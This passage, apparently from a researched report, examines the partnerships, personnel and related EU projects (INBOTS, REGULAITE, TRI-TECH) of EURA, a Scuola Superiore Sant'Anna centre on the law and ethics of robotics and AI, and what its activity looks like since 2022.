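EURA names two universities as collaborating institutions and is linked to each through one person. The first is the University of Vienna, where Coeckelbergh's research group studies the philosophy of media and technology, including robots and AI. He has been a professor there since 2015, according to the University of Vienna's *Mark Coeckelbergh*, and the university still listed him in August 2026. He also holds a research chair in Prague and a guest professorship at Uppsala. EURA is one of his many affiliations, so his listing at Vienna does not show that EURA and the university still work together.

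The second is City Law School in London. EURA writes that having McDonagh as a senior fellow "assures the cooperation" between the two. It describes the school as expert in EU constitutional law, the internal market, human rights, competition and immigration, but doesn't mention robots or AI. That expertise would have strengthened the European side of a Jean Monnet centre. The tie is less certain than the one with Vienna because it depends on McDonagh remaining both a fellow of EURA and a member of City's staff.

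EURA lists another partner, the Research Centre of European Private Law (ReCEPL) in Naples, which dates from 2016. It compares private law across European countries and drafts proposals for legislation. Gaeta is a fellow there, so this partnership also has an obvious personal link to EURA. Unlike the other two people with such links, she was still on EURA's list of junior fellows in 2026.

### INBOTS and who ran it

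EURA's most substantial partnership was with INBOTS, a project that brought together engineers, businesses, lawyers, ethicists and the public. Judging by EU and partner records, the Spanish National Research Council coordinated INBOTS, although Sant'Anna's announcement of the September 2018 conference described the project as "coordinated by Andrea Bertolini". CORDIS, the official EU record, gives the coordinator's address as Madrid and lists an institution in Pisa among 24 other participants. DIN, the German standards institute and a partner in the project, lists the Spanish council first among the partners and Sant'Anna further down.

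Bertolini had a smaller role. According to his older EURA profile, *Director & Scientific Coordinator*, he was scientific coordinator of one work package, on liability and risk management, from 2017. This matches the fifth of the seven work packages in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Its researchers were to propose a regulatory and risk-management framework. They analysed European and national rules on standards, safety certification and liability, followed new AI initiatives, stayed in contact with the authorities, and put the results in a white paper.

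Sant'Anna may have meant that Bertolini coordinated only the school's part of the project. Other partners were just as imprecise about who led it. *Inclusive Robotics for a Better Society*, from the Irish research centre ADAPT, calls INBOTS "a project led by Bert Gordijn".

INBOTS also helps explain EURA's choice of partners. CORDIS lists one participant in central Vienna and another at the London postcode of City's main campus. Coeckelbergh's *INBOTS* lists the project among his own and dates it from January 2018 to June 2021. EURA's two collaborating universities were therefore probably already working with Sant'Anna when the centre began. EURA's abbreviation ELSE also appears in the INBOTS reports as the name for one group of partners.

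EURA's network page lists two more projects. CONBOTS used robots and augmented reality to help children learn handwriting and beginners learn a musical instrument by letting two people feel each other's movements through connected machines. FRICoRe, a University of Trento project, is about applying EU law consistently in fields such as consumer protection, migration and health. These entries are weak evidence of joint work because EURA does not explain what it contributed to either project, and its description of FRICoRe ends with a list of expertise copied from INBOTS.

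### EURA among Sant'Anna's other projects

Sant'Anna has other groups working on law, ethics and technology that are not part of EURA. One of them, LIDER-Lab, under the law professor Giovanni Comandé, runs its own programme, even on subjects that would suit EURA. In 2024 it organised a competition at the Internet Festival to design a tool that helps people understand and follow the AI Act's legal and technical requirements (Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, 2024). The competition was part of LeADS, an EU project that trains data scientists to take account of the law.

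TRI-TECH, one of Alberto Pirni's ethics projects, is also separate from EURA, though Pirni taught at the first summer school. TRI-TECH's *TRust in Technology* describes research into whether older people can come to trust the robots that help care for them, and how to assess and improve that relationship. It takes autonomy, relationships, vulnerability and meaning as its guiding values. DIRPOLIS, which is also part of EURA, is a partner in TRI-TECH. EURA's first workshop, in 2020, asked a similar question about trust in artificial agents.

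REGULAITE's connection to EURA is less clear. This Erasmus+ project ran from January 2022 to March 2024 and produced training on the ethics and regulation of AI. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *REGULAITE* names Sant'Anna as coordinator and Bertolini as scientific director, but lists the project under DIRPOLIS and does not mention EURA. According to AI4Europe's *REGULAITE*, the partners were the Italian innovation park Kilometro Rosso, Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, University College Cork and the Portuguese vocational school Epralima.

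They made a free video course in English, Italian, Portuguese and German for lawyers, policymakers, trainers and managers of smaller companies. EURA's boot camp had much the same audience. REGULAITE therefore continued EURA's teaching in substance, with the same director and money from the same EU programme, but it was formally a DIRPOLIS project.

### Activity since 2022

The last event listed on EURA's home page is the conference of December 2022. Guarini Global is a law and technology programme at New York University, and its *EURA Conference* (2022) confirms that the conference took place. Sant'Anna has continued to organise AI events since then, but under other names. In May 2026 it coordinated the third edition of Ethos+Tekhne, a two-day AI school in Brussels. Sant'Anna Magazine's *Ethos+Tekhne* (2026) credits the school to EELISA, an alliance of European engineering universities, in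 collaboration with the UN's training and research institute.

The evidence that EURA still existed in 2025 and 2026 concerns its people. The centre has updated its list of junior fellows, and Fedorczyk went to New York as a EURA research fellow. Bertolini's book, article and parliamentary evidence all date from 2025, although EURA's page about him did not yet list the book. In September 2026, the Internet Festival's website still listed him as the centre's director.
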